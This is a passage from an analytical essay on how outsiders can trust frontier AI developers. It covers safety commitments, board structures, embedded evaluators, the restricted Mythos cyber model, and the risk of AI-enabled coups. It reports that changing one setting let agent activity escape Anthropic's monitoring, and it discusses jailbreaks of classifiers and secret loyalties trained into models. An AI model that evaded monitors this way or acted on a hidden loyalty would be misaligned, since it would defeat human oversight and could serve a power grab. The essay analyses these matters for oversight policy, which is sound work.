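| Anthropic | Activated stricter safeguards in 2025 when it couldn't rule out that a model needed them | Dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (2026) |
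| OpenAI | Paused Astra when it reached the "Critical" level for hacking | Promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI (2023), and never delivered it, according to Fortune |
| Google | Published a safety framework ahead of the deadline that companies agreed in Seoul | Removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons (2025) |
| xAI | Published a draft framework in time for the same deadline | Missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months (2025) |

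Few of these are simple lies. Anthropic and Google withdrew their promises openly, but that doesn't help an outsider who had relied on them. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Krishan describes reversals of military bans across the industry.

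Some kept promises are better evidence of trustworthiness than others. Publishing a framework costs a company very little, but delaying a new model is expensive, so the Astra pause is the best evidence in the table of a developer accepting a real cost. However, OpenAI paused Astra after the Hugging Face attack, when many people were watching, so the pause is limited evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

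Former employees can tell outsiders whether a company keeps its word, but until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. The agreements were secret until the press found out, and OpenAI then released former employees from them. While the agreements lasted, an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or had agreed not to criticise the company.

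### Who can overrule the people in charge

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual ownership structures, which they present as protection against commercial pressure. Anthropic described its structure when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune explained the details that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. OpenAI adopted its structure in an October 2025 restructuring that the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed.

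| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Limits on the overseers' own interests | Trustees may not directly hold company stock | The Foundation itself owned about 26% of the company at the restructuring |
| Who has most votes on other matters | Seven co-founders, whose single joint share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Ordinary shareholders, of whom Microsoft was the largest, with about 27% |
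| Power over a particular model | Runs through the board | A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release |
| How the arrangement can end | The founders lose their vote if fewer than three remain in their holding company for 90 days; the trust's power has no end date but can be amended | The Foundation's control has no fixed end date |

These structures mainly improve incentives. An investor who wants Anthropic to release a model early can't replace the board, and OpenAI's directors have to put the company's mission ahead of profit on safety questions. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and it's probably good that they can do so without losing their joint vote.

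But this kind of structure protects founders from their shareholders even if the founders are careless. The founders' share keeps power with the seven people who have it now, so it is only as good as their intentions and judgement. Amodei is one of the seven, and a public shareholder who thinks he is taking too much risk can do almost nothing about it.

The bodies that oversee the boards aren't very independent either. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee, although the chair of the safety committee did not. These people can hold managers to account, but no voter or court appoints them, and they don't answer directly to outsiders.

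Formal power can also fail when somebody tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had full legal authority over the company but couldn't enforce their decision, whether or not it was right. Anthropic's trust hasn't had a public test like that.

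### What outsiders would need to see

Brundage's essay starts from the other end. Instead of asking who deserves trust, he asks what outsiders would need to know before they could be confident that a developer isn't a serious danger to them. His list has four items:

- The developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else to cause one, or let thieves take its technology and do so.
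- What it says about its risks and precautions is complete and accurate.
- What it says about how people use its technology is complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, there would be visible signs early enough to act on.

Shortly before the US election of November 2024, he thought no testing before release had come close to this standard. A developer that discloses enough to convince people may also give away trade secrets or weaken its security. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence. He also suggests that the law could require every company to share certain information, so that no company loses out by sharing first.

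Brundage also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false claims of safety. An employee might reveal that a company has a secret data centre, or that it shows its auditors a different model from the one it uses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards people who report financial fraud. The scheme would have to avoid paying people to leak dangerous designs or to stage the wrongdoing they report. Its main attractions are that it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation and that fear of being reported may make a company behave better even if nobody reports it.

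### The proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers recommended in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI research done by AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Hinton, Bengio, Clune, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

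The paper shows why outsiders need inside information. A crucial unknown is the return to research effort, *r*, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, stays at the same rate if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. The available estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9 but are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. To estimate *r* better, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI that does research, and only the companies have those figures.

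Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider compulsory, standardised reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast progress is, who decides to give AI more responsibility, how people oversee it, and any incidents inside the company. Existing laws either don't cover this use of AI properly or don't specify what to report. Governments could go further and require independent testing of a system before the company uses it internally, or place auditors or supervisors inside companies.

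Chan and colleagues' other recommendations would add accountability. Governments could make safety measures a condition of further development, limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, require some work to be done on computers with no outside connection, and prepare to pause particular research in data centres. Chan and colleagues also point out that governments need watching, because a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

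Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, which makes it somewhat more credible because they presumably know how little outsiders can see. But they wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit either company to anything.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

GovAI has developed the idea of inside auditors in much more detail. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with about the same access as its own risk staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials.

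In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting changed the label on an agent's activity, which then escaped monitoring entirely. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who had only read Anthropic's description of its monitoring would have been unlikely to find this one.

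The other trial was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six because they had further questions about the data. They couldn't query the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools. According to Gioino, Chan told reporters that these tools were "super, super unreliable".

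Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with three subjects. The evaluators would test whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour and whether anyone acts on the alarms. They would check whether AI agents can get round their restrictions. And they would examine models at several points during training, because a bad tendency might appear halfway through and be hard to see in the finished model. They would also interview staff and compare the answers with the official documents.

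Findings from a single visit would go out of date quickly, so the evaluators should stay on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present. The evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions.

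A report every three months is frequent by the standards of most audits. But if research became ten times faster, each report would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The evaluators' private access, and whom they can call when they see something alarming, would then matter much more than their publications. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go first to a senior employee, then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's trust, and to a government only if those fail. All of these except the government are part of the developer or oversee it from within.

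Charnock and colleagues say a contract could reassure nervous developers by allowing them to withdraw before the evaluators publish. That would undo much of the benefit, because a company could collect favourable reports and leave when an unfavourable one was coming. They also acknowledge that voluntary assessments expose well-meaning developers to embarrassment and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse to take part. Counts of disclosed incidents have the same problem, since they make developers that disclose incidents look worse than those that hide them.

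Amodei has promised to host evaluators permanently, and Altman has promised them employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in asking for more resources, but the two trials support the warning.

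### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company's money has a reason to be lenient. More than 100 researchers and practitioners, including Hinton, address this in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. They say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but the letter doesn't say where the funding should come from.

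METR and Redwood evaluators worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days, but a permanent presence at several companies would need many more people than donations are likely to support. The usual alternative, as in financial auditing, is for each company to pay its own auditor while the law tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. In the US, for example, audit staff can't take a senior financial job at a client within a year of auditing it. The states and the White House have so far followed this model. Illinois requires large developers to retain their own auditors, and the White House's voluntary accord has companies hire theirs.

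Bank supervision is a better model. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which Chan and colleagues mention as a precedent, keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. It is funded mostly by fees from the banks it supervises, but they can't choose the examiner or stop paying after a bad report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after Chan and colleagues published their paper, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police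 yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

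The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards it will presumably check, and it has no deadline for finishing. The pledges remain voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force, which would make the auditors much more useful. Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, is not among the six.

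| Means of checking | What it would reveal | Who pays | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports (Chan and colleagues) | How much research AI does, how fast progress is, internal incidents | Developers compile them; governments could fund outside measurement | Anything the form doesn't ask about, and errors that nobody checks |
| Embedded evaluators (Charnock and colleagues) | Whether monitoring, limits on agents and training work as the developer says | Undecided, but no payment may depend on findings | Trade secrets, subjects outside the agreed scope, conversations that staff move elsewhere |
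| Auditors under the accord | Whether a company follows its own controls, presumably | The company | Unclear, since no deadline requires a finished audit |
| Rewards for whistleblowers (Brundage) | Secret projects and false statements | A public authority, if it follows the American fraud scheme | Whatever no insider reports |

These methods mainly make a developer's intentions matter less. None reveals them directly, though a developer that keeps letting evaluators in after a bad report has given fairly good evidence of its intentions. Outsiders could also use these methods to learn a good deal about a developer's competence.

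### Whether trust can cross a border

All of this assumes that developers, auditors and governments share a legal system. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring are American, and so are the courts that could enforce its terms. Chinese officials have no role in this oversight, and American officials have just as little authority over developers in China.

A developer's accountability to its own government can make foreign governments trust it less. Washington's power to give Anthropic orders may reassure an American, but someone in Beijing may see it as the main danger, especially after press reports that Claude was used in a war. Brundage's list requires that a developer isn't planning to harm others on purpose. A company that supplies a country's armed forces can hardly convince that country's adversaries of this, however careful its engineers are. Americans could have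 the same worry about a Chinese developer that answers to its own government.

The high stakes make the distrust worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack it beforehand to prevent this. A Chinese planner would not feel much safer knowing that the American company in the lead had the best safety grade.

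Scientists in the two countries can agree on what would be dangerous. In 2024 an international group proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab then worked with Western colleagues on how to apply it. They note in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that nobody has made clear what counts as meaningful approval. A company could claim to respect the line even if a person approved a thousand changes a day without reading them, and a foreign government would have no way to find out.

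Countries that distrusted each other have still checked particular facts. American and Soviet scientists ran a joint experiment in 1988 to test whether they could measure each other's underground nuclear explosions, and treaty inspectors later visited weapons sites. The inspections had narrow limits. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, for instance, may visit only agreed points within a declared site, and the state must approve each inspector.

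The equivalent for AI would be to count chips and watch large data centres, since training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. Brundage thinks such tracking is necessary because people will otherwise always suspect a secret project. But he notes that China is trying to build its own chip supply, which will make the chips harder to track. He suggests running trials at companies before asking armed forces to allow scrutiny. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incident reports and develop ways to verify an agreement before they need one.

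Inspectors might one day confirm that a foreign data centre isn't training a model above an agreed size. That would give each side a reason to slow down without having to trust the other's character, though it wouldn't show that the data centre's owner is a good actor.

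## What follows if only a few hold the capability

Even a developer that passes every inspection ends up with a capability that other people lack. Premise 5 is that this drawback is acceptable, at least until the rules are in place.

When only a few hold a capability, the most familiar worry is market power. A company with the best model can overcharge its customers or use the model to stay ahead of its rivals. Another worry is political power, because a small group with much stronger AI than anyone else might be able to ignore voters, courts and soldiers. The arrangement is also fragile. If criminals or hostile states steal the capability or build their own, while most hospitals, banks and software maintainers have nothing comparable, keeping it from the public will mainly have weakened the defenders.

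People argued about this mostly in the abstract until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic built a model it thought too dangerous to sell.

### A model for about fifty organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said it had no plans to make the model generally available and chose a restricted release, giving access only to selected users.

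The programme's founding announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model defensively, to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

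Anthropic expected other developers to have such models soon, and not all of them would be careful. Defenders who got the capability first could fix the worst flaws before then. In the weeks before the announcement, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which doesn't reveal them but lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't changed its account.

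Giving defenders time to fix weaknesses before others have the capability is probably the best reason for leaving it with a few organisations, because the arrangement is meant to be temporary. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the model actually is and what the defenders manage to fix.

### How large the jump was

An attacker needs two skills. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that weakness, for example by finding the exact input that makes the program run the attacker's commands.

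Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics who thought the two models were about equal were relying partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

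The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

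If Epoch AI is right, the restriction is easier to defend than it might seem. Defenders mostly need to know where the flaws are, and public models were already good at finding them. Attackers can do little without an exploit, so Anthropic withheld more from them than from defenders. Defenders still lost something, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves a lot of checking.

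### What the defenders repaired

Partners with their own security staff found many vulnerabilities. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

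Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was a different story. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and these are its figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
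| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws with a patch | 75 |

Anthropic explained that most maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and that some fix flaws without announcing the fix. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The 90 days are now over. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. About three and a half months later, Anthropic's ledger showed 202 fixed and another 2,096 reported without a confirmed fix, according to the security company VulnCheck. At that rate of about 30 patches a month, maintainers would need almost six years to fix the remaining 2,096, although unannounced fixes make the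 true rate somewhat higher.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. Anthropic has a standard reason for withholding them, which is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But it promised to release the details once patches were widely in place, and there are so few patches that the details could stay secret for years.

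Given AISI's gap of four to seven months, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or somewhat later if Mythos Preview was as unusual as Epoch AI thinks. Mozilla could do a great deal with that head start. Volunteers could do much less, and more people to check reports and write patches would have helped them more than another six months. Wider access to the model would have helped only if volunteers had used it for checking and patching instead of producing more reports.

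### Who got in, and when

The first group left out an obvious defender, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency did not have the model. The National Security Agency, which also spies on foreign networks, was using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had briefed the civilian agency on what the model could do, but the agency could not use it to look for flaws.

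European officials had to wait until June, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect over 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need tools this good.

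| Date in 2026 | Who could use the strongest models | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Everything, for everyone else |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Everything, for everyone else |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5 | Hacking, most biology and chemistry, some AI research |
| 12 June | No customers | Everything |
| 1 July | The public and approved partners again | Much the same as on 9 June |
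| 1 September | The public, through Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic now allowed some searching for flaws |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for three levels of access | Depended on the level |

Apart from the interruption in June, the table is good evidence that a company can widen access in stages, though Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to do so. The small-group stage that began in April 2026 lasted two months, and the public version cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. A company trying to exploit a monopoly would have behaved differently, so the case against Anthropic on market power has to rest on something other than price.

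### The same model with more locks

Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, except that separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. When a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get round the classifiers, and did not find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

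Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from thinking no safeguards were sufficient to a public release in under three months. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. On 9 June, it judged its own robust enough. The final test results may have arrived that week, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

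Theft is a bigger weakness in any restricted release. Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on both models, that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such states were making it a priority, but a restricted release still most reliably keeps out people who follow the rules.

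### The use that Anthropic kept for itself

The launch announcement left out one of the restrictions. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would also give worse help to people trying to develop frontier language models. The original wording, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

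Unlike the other safeguards, this one was invisible to users. Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model's internal workings to make the answer less useful. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But a researcher whose experiment failed wouldn't have known whether the problem was the idea or the model's advice.

The plan drew a furious reaction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". According to Futurism, Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect told Wired that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and revised the system card on 11 June.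 It now visibly sends requests of this kind to a weaker model, as it does with requests about hacking.

So Anthropic removed the secrecy but kept the limit. According to the revised text, it kept the limit because it might otherwise speed up developers whose models carry similar risks but lack similar safeguards, though the company is uncertain how severe this danger is.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers were using these models for this kind of work, and they had Mythos Preview in March, before the public had heard of it. Anthropic later looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked the model what it would have done next. A second AI system preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November.

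Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, proposed that the developer with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued, in a thread that Willison (2026) reposted, that the frontier would then by definition not advance, and no company would become dangerously powerful. In his view, Anthropic was doing the reverse, which advanced the frontier and added to its own lead.

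Howard's "by definition" claim doesn't hold. If the second-best developer may use the best model to build a better one, it will overtake the leader and advance the frontier. The two would then swap roles, and this could continue indefinitely. People can also improve AI with older tools. His rule would do much more to prevent one company from pulling away than to slow everybody down. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown. He wants self-improving AI to be as open as possible, and was only saying what a company that does want a slowdown should do.

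His charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's limit as legitimate even if the motive is partly commercial, though it calls the original secrecy a serious mistake. Companies aren't normally obliged to help their competitors, but Anthropic presented the limit as a safety measure, and it improves safety only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it turns away. By July Anthropic knew that its models had broken into three organisations. The limit may also do little for safety because rivals can still use Anthropic's weaker models and other developers' strong ones.

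### Howard's case for openness

Howard had made the general argument three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which criticized a proposal to license the development of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so the only way to make such a model safe is to limit the public to a narrow service. The people inside the company keep the full model, which they can retrain, study and use without restrictions. If AI becomes very powerful, he argued, the difference between the two groups becomes very large.

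Limiting the capability to a few would attract people who want power. They would steal the weights, bribe somebody for them, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control access. Those with the full model could use it to build the next one faster, so the gap between them and everyone else would grow. Howard proposed trusting the public instead, as Enlightenment thinkers had when they asked what would happen if everyone could vote. Most people are not malicious, and with good tools they could find and counter threats together, as they often do with open-source software. He would regulate dangerous uses of AI and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, but would not restrict the development of models.

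Parts of this have proved accurate. The gap between the public model and the full one is now an official feature of Anthropic's products, and the company's staff use the full model to help build its successor.

Other parts of Howard's argument have aged badly, including the claim that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when somebody uses them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can be misused inside the company or stolen before any release. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was still in development. If OpenAI was "using" it by testing it, then nobody can develop a model without using it. A law about public uses would still have missed the attack.

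Experience with software flaws also counts against Howard's optimism about defenders. Many people were free to inspect OpenBSD for 27 years but missed the flaw. When maintainers learned about flaws, most had not released a fix three months later. They are the kind of well-meaning people Howard has in mind, but they are short of time, and an attacker needs only one flaw they haven't fixed.

Howard could reply that the same bug is a reason to give better tools to more people, and he may well be right about software. The argument is much less convincing for biology, where one malicious user could do enormous damage and nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system in two weeks.

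Publishing weights is also irreversible. If Fable 5 had turned out to be too dangerous, Anthropic could have switched it off, but it couldn't have switched off copies that people had downloaded. Publishing weights may sometimes be right, but a developer should want stronger evidence before doing so than before taking a step it can undo.

### Defenders whom the safeguards locked out

The Hugging Face incident is the best example so far of the fragility Howard's side worries about. To work out what the intruder had done, the company's staff had to give an AI model large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face explained, the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they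 could run on their own machines.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) found it infuriating that a company under attack from OpenAI's models couldn't get help from OpenAI's models. He suspects that restrictions meant to make people safer are having the opposite effect. He adds that Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread his article about the attack.

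The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the safeguards do more harm than good, because we can see the defenders they frustrate but not the attacks they prevent. Hugging Face also managed well with a model some months behind the best. Defenders often can, since reading the records of an attack is easier than carrying one out. An open-weight model of that strength was arguably a useful reserve, and it would not have been available if nobody published weights.

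Developers can partly solve this by checking who people are. Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals existed in May and gained its three levels of access in October. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 will also search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still blocks the riskier requests. These changes help firms that plan ahead, but a small company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday needs access that day, so some form of emergency approval would help it more than another level of access.

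### The government decides whom to trust

In April, Anthropic alone chose who could use its strongest model, but by July the US government had a large say in that choice. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with the government before releasing them (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*). The government could have a model for up to 30 days before its release, and the order expressly stated that it did not create a licence (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, October 2026).

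On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because US export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. ENISA lost access eleven days after getting it, and American partners lost Mythos 5 as well.

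Officials withdrew Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak in which somebody asked it to fix software flaws. Willison had the impression that they didn't understand the difference between finding a flaw and turning it into a weapon. If so, they withdrew the model over an ability that public models already had. According to notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved. The models were available again on 1 July.

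OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the order calls it. That seems right, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days will ask for permission even when the law doesn't require it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell what a developer has to do to pass.

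Critics of self-appointed developers had asked for some of this. A government that can stop a company within hours holds it to account far more effectively than any safety index does. The government could do this only because Anthropic had kept the weights. But a regulator that does not publish its standards can punish a company it dislikes as easily as a dangerous one. The government also created the fragility it presumably wanted to prevent, because organisations using Mythos 5 to protect hospitals and power grids all lost it at once.

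Foreigners have a further reason to worry. In September 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warned about entrenching US laboratories. French politicians from the far right to the far left had already treated the June ban as proof that Europe couldn't rely on foreign companies for something so important. A European agency can now depend on a model that Washington may switch off, use an open-weight model that is probably Chinese, or wait for a strong European one. American developers can build on the world's best models because they own them.

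### Fewer people to refuse

A government can correct most problems of market power and weak defences if it chooses to. The political worry is that a small group, possibly inside the government, could gain power that no one else can check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen.

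People who wanted to seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers had to obey and officials had to keep the state running, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do this work, the plotters would need far fewer people. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to the successors it helps to build. Or a few people might have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

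Mythos Preview was nowhere near enough for a coup. It could break into computers but couldn't replace an army, and dozens of organisations had it, including agencies of two governments. But it is a slightly uncomfortable example of the arrangement that would make a coup possible. One company decided who could use the model without safeguards, and two months later the executive branch of one government could take it away from everybody else. In its April announcement, Anthropic called the model's abilities another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A decisive lead protects Americans from foreign rivals, but not from whoever controls that lead.

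Wide release would help with some of these dangers more than others. If opponents of a coup had equally good AI, the plotters' exclusive use of it would no longer be a problem. A secret loyalty could survive even in a model with a million users, because the model might act on it only when the right person gave an order. Finding it would take auditors who can examine the training as well as the finished model. Stopping a president from giving obedient AI systems to the army would take laws about what the armed forces may use, since no release policy could prevent it.

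Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties who can check each other. This addresses the risk of a coup better than publishing the weights, which would also help people who want to cause harm without seizing power. Sharing them this way would rule out leaving the strongest models with a single developer, however careful, if the people who run it could use them with nobody watching. Some people would go further and give the work to public laboratories, but a government that runs such a laboratory may itself be planning the coup.

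### Using only public models for AI research

Howard's complaint suggests a simple rule, that developers may use only publicly released models for their own AI research. A LessWrong post, *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, proposes something close to this, that developers open their internal models to competitors and outside testers. A company would then gain little by racing to improve itself, because its rivals would get each improvement too. Outsiders could also have examined OpenAI's prototype before it got loose.

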